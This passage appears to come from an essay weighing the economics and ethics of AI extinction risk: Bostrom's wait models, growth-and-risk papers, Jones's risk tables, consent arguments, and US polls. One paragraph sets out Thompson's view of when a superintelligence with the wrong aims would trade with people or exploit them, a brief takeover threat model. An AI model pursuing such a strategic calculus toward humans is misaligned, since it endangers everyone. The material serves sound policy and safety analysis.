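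The 2.5% is the yearly death rate in Bostrom's 2026 models, not an estimate of extinction risk. For someone who cares only about staying alive, dying of a heart attack is as bad as dying with everyone else, so the same rule applies with a much larger *h*. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war might likewise accept a launch risk of nearly 9%, even if humanity's background risk were only 0.1%.

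The rule assumes that a successful launch would remove the background risk and that nothing else would reduce it in the meantime. The second assumption is doubtful, because health authorities can test sewage for new diseases, specialised AI can help design vaccines, and governments can agree to keep fewer nuclear weapons ready to fire. If such measures cut the background risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, the best wait would grow from 29 years to 51. But if AI less capable than superintelligence made it easier to design a bioweapon, the background risk would rise and the best wait would shrink.

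### Growing out of danger

In *Existential risk and growth* (2020), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that faster economic growth can make humanity safer. He says people may be living through a "time of perils", in which they have the technology to destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As people grow richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Faster growth can raise the yearly risk, but it shortens the dangerous period.

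Suppose humanity would become safe once it was four times as rich as it is now. At 2% growth a year, that would take 70 years, and a yearly risk of 0.1% would add up to about 6.8%. At 4% growth, it would take 35 years. Even if the faster growth raised the yearly risk by half, the total would fall to about 5.1%. If it more than doubled the yearly risk, the total would be higher than at 2% growth.

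According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers probably come from new technology. If so, the model gives little reason to expect the risk to fall as people grow richer. The model's 2024 revision, written with Philip Trammell, addresses this by tying risk to technology and letting society give up some consumption for safety.

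In the revised model, freezing technology forever makes an eventual catastrophe certain if existing technology carries a constant risk each year, however small. Moving through dangerous levels of technology quickly reduces the total risk, though the gain may be modest. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, skipping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

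The result is different for transition risk, where the danger comes from introducing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose that doubling the speed of development multiplies the yearly risk by 2^*ζ*. Since development takes half as many years, the total risk is multiplied by 2^(*ζ* − 1). If *ζ* is ½, doubling the speed cuts the total risk by 29%. If *ζ* is 1, speed makes no difference, just as the danger of pulling a trigger six times does not depend on how quickly one does it. If *ζ* is 2, the total risk doubles.

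Superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, and rushing probably increases the danger because developers have less time to test each system before building the next. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports general economic growth better than it supports a race to build superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. They add that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research.

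In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high", though this depends partly on good policy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more cautious, arguing from similar models that if richer societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth, that is a reason to take safety more seriously now.

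### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Charles Jones calculates how much risk of extinction economic growth could justify. He imagines AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society must decide how long to run it. Jones says the risk figures are made up, but the example shows what the answer depends on.

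The most important number is *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to half of what it was if *γ* is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That point comes much sooner when *γ* is high:

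| *γ* | Years to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls from ten times consumption to five times. A year of life is already worth six times the average American's consumption, so the average American should stop running the AI at once in all three cases. Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With *γ* at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, someone who consumed half as much as the average American would want to run the AI until their consumption had risen by about 71%.

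Jones then considers AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction at launch and might also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
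|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% because, when *γ* is 2, the value of a year of life has a ceiling. If a year is worth 6 units at today's consumption, it can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. People should accept a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%, to go from 6 to 7 at once. But ordinary growth would bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

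The value of longer lives has no such ceiling, since two good years are worth about twice as much as one. Jones says that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units", because both change people's chance of being alive. In his model, with *γ* at 2, halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify an extinction risk of about 26%, far more than infinite wealth would.

It is therefore crucial whether halving the death rate requires advanced AI. If ordinary medicine or specialised AI would halve it anyway, the extra growth from advanced AI would justify a risk of only about 4%. On this model, a risk of 10% or 20% is acceptable only if advanced AI brings a medical benefit that less dangerous methods would not.

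*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that when *γ* is above 1, people should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much growth AI brings. Jones considers values of 1 or below unappealing, because they imply that infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the highest risk worth taking, depending on what AI provides. If AI provides infinite consumption and *γ* is 2, the highest risk worth taking falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when he lowers the discount rate. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too.

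The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because the two papers compare different choices. Jones compares launching AI now with never having it, whereas Bostrom considers a delay that makes the launch safer. If a century of research could remove most of the risk, later generations could have long lives without a gamble of 91%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety improves. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that many people consider extinction worse.

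Society can also pay to reduce the danger. In later work, Jones estimates that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert a catastrophe from AI (cited in Thompson, 2026, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*).

Thompson doubts that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would necessarily destroy humanity. He argues that the worst outcome would happen only if people could not punish the AI, they could not escape to a rival AI, and the first AI cared little about the future. If any of these conditions failed, the AI might do better by trading with people or taking only part of what they produce. A ruler who wants taxes next year has a similar reason not to ruin his subjects. Thompson's argument works only while people produce something the AI wants. If its robots could do all human work more cheaply, it would have less reason to spare people.

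### The benefits need many links, the harm only one

The weak links that hold back AI's benefits could also bring its harms sooner. A restaurant needs cooks, waiters, suppliers and electricity to serve dinner, so losing any one can close it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that someone who wants to do harm may likewise need to damage only one link. His example is someone using AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

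In the two-task economy used earlier to explain bottlenecks, making one task ten times as productive raised output by 82%, and making it a tenth as productive would cut output by 82%. Further improvement to that task could at most bring output to twice its original level, while further damage could reduce it to zero.

In models such as *The A.I. Dilemma*, growth and danger arrive together. A serious objection is that the danger could come first, in which case people might face years of risk before they saw much of the benefit. This applies to limited AI too, since a system could be excellent at hacking and poor at everything else.

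However, attackers face bottlenecks too. A terrorist with a design for a virus would still need to make it, keep it stable and spread it, and failing at any of these could ruin the attack. This offers some reassurance about biological weapons but much less about hacking, which attackers can do entirely by computer.

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and banks can keep backup systems so that one failure does not stop all payments. These measures would reduce the asymmetry without giving up the benefits. But defenders have to protect every important part of a system, and many hospitals and small companies are slow to install even software updates. The asymmetry is a good reason to strengthen vulnerable systems before releasing AI that could attack them, though it does not show that the benefits can never justify the risk.

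### Who may take the gamble?

Even if launching superintelligence would raise everyone's life expectancy, an AI company would not necessarily have the right to launch it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passengers. The driver at least asks their permission, whereas AI companies have not asked the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

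The benefits of AI could be worth far more than five minutes, so Bostrom prefers to compare its development to heart surgery. But surgeons normally need the patient's consent, even for an operation that is likely to help. Häggström complains that Bostrom's 2026 paper never mentions consent.

Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk for the chance that AI would save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If 35 releases each had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would be only 49%. The risks may not be independent, because a safe model is some evidence that a similar one will be safe. But the warning still applies to companies that keep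 releasing more capable systems, since each could be dangerous in a new way.

Häggström accepts that medical consent does not transfer easily to decisions that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, one objector could stop almost any large project, and technological progress would end. In 2025, he called for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In 2026, he suggested asking for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

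An advocate can reply that a ban also imposes a risk of death without consent. Someone dying of cancer might want to accept the risks of advanced AI, but a majority of healthy voters could prevent it. This is a fair objection to giving one side an automatic right to decide, but it doesn't justify giving a company that right either. Many people also think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an existing one. A world vote would also leave out future generations, who have the most at stake on the impersonal view.

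Nobody has held such a vote, but recent polls give some idea of what Americans want. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

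Other polls asked about superintelligence directly. A September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette defined it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In that survey, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its questions call for some caution, but the independent AP-NORC poll also found little demand for faster development.

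CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that its benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it. Those questions were about AI in general, so they don't show whether people who support a system that reads medical scans would also support one that outthinks every human.

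These polls show that AI companies do not have the public's consent for a race to superintelligence, at least in the United States, which has only about 4% of the world's population. They are much weaker evidence about what people would agree to under stricter conditions. Häggström expects most people to reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, but these polls do not test that. Pollsters could ask people to choose between a treatment for ageing in 20 years with a 5% risk of human extinction and the same treatment in 40 years with a 1% risk.
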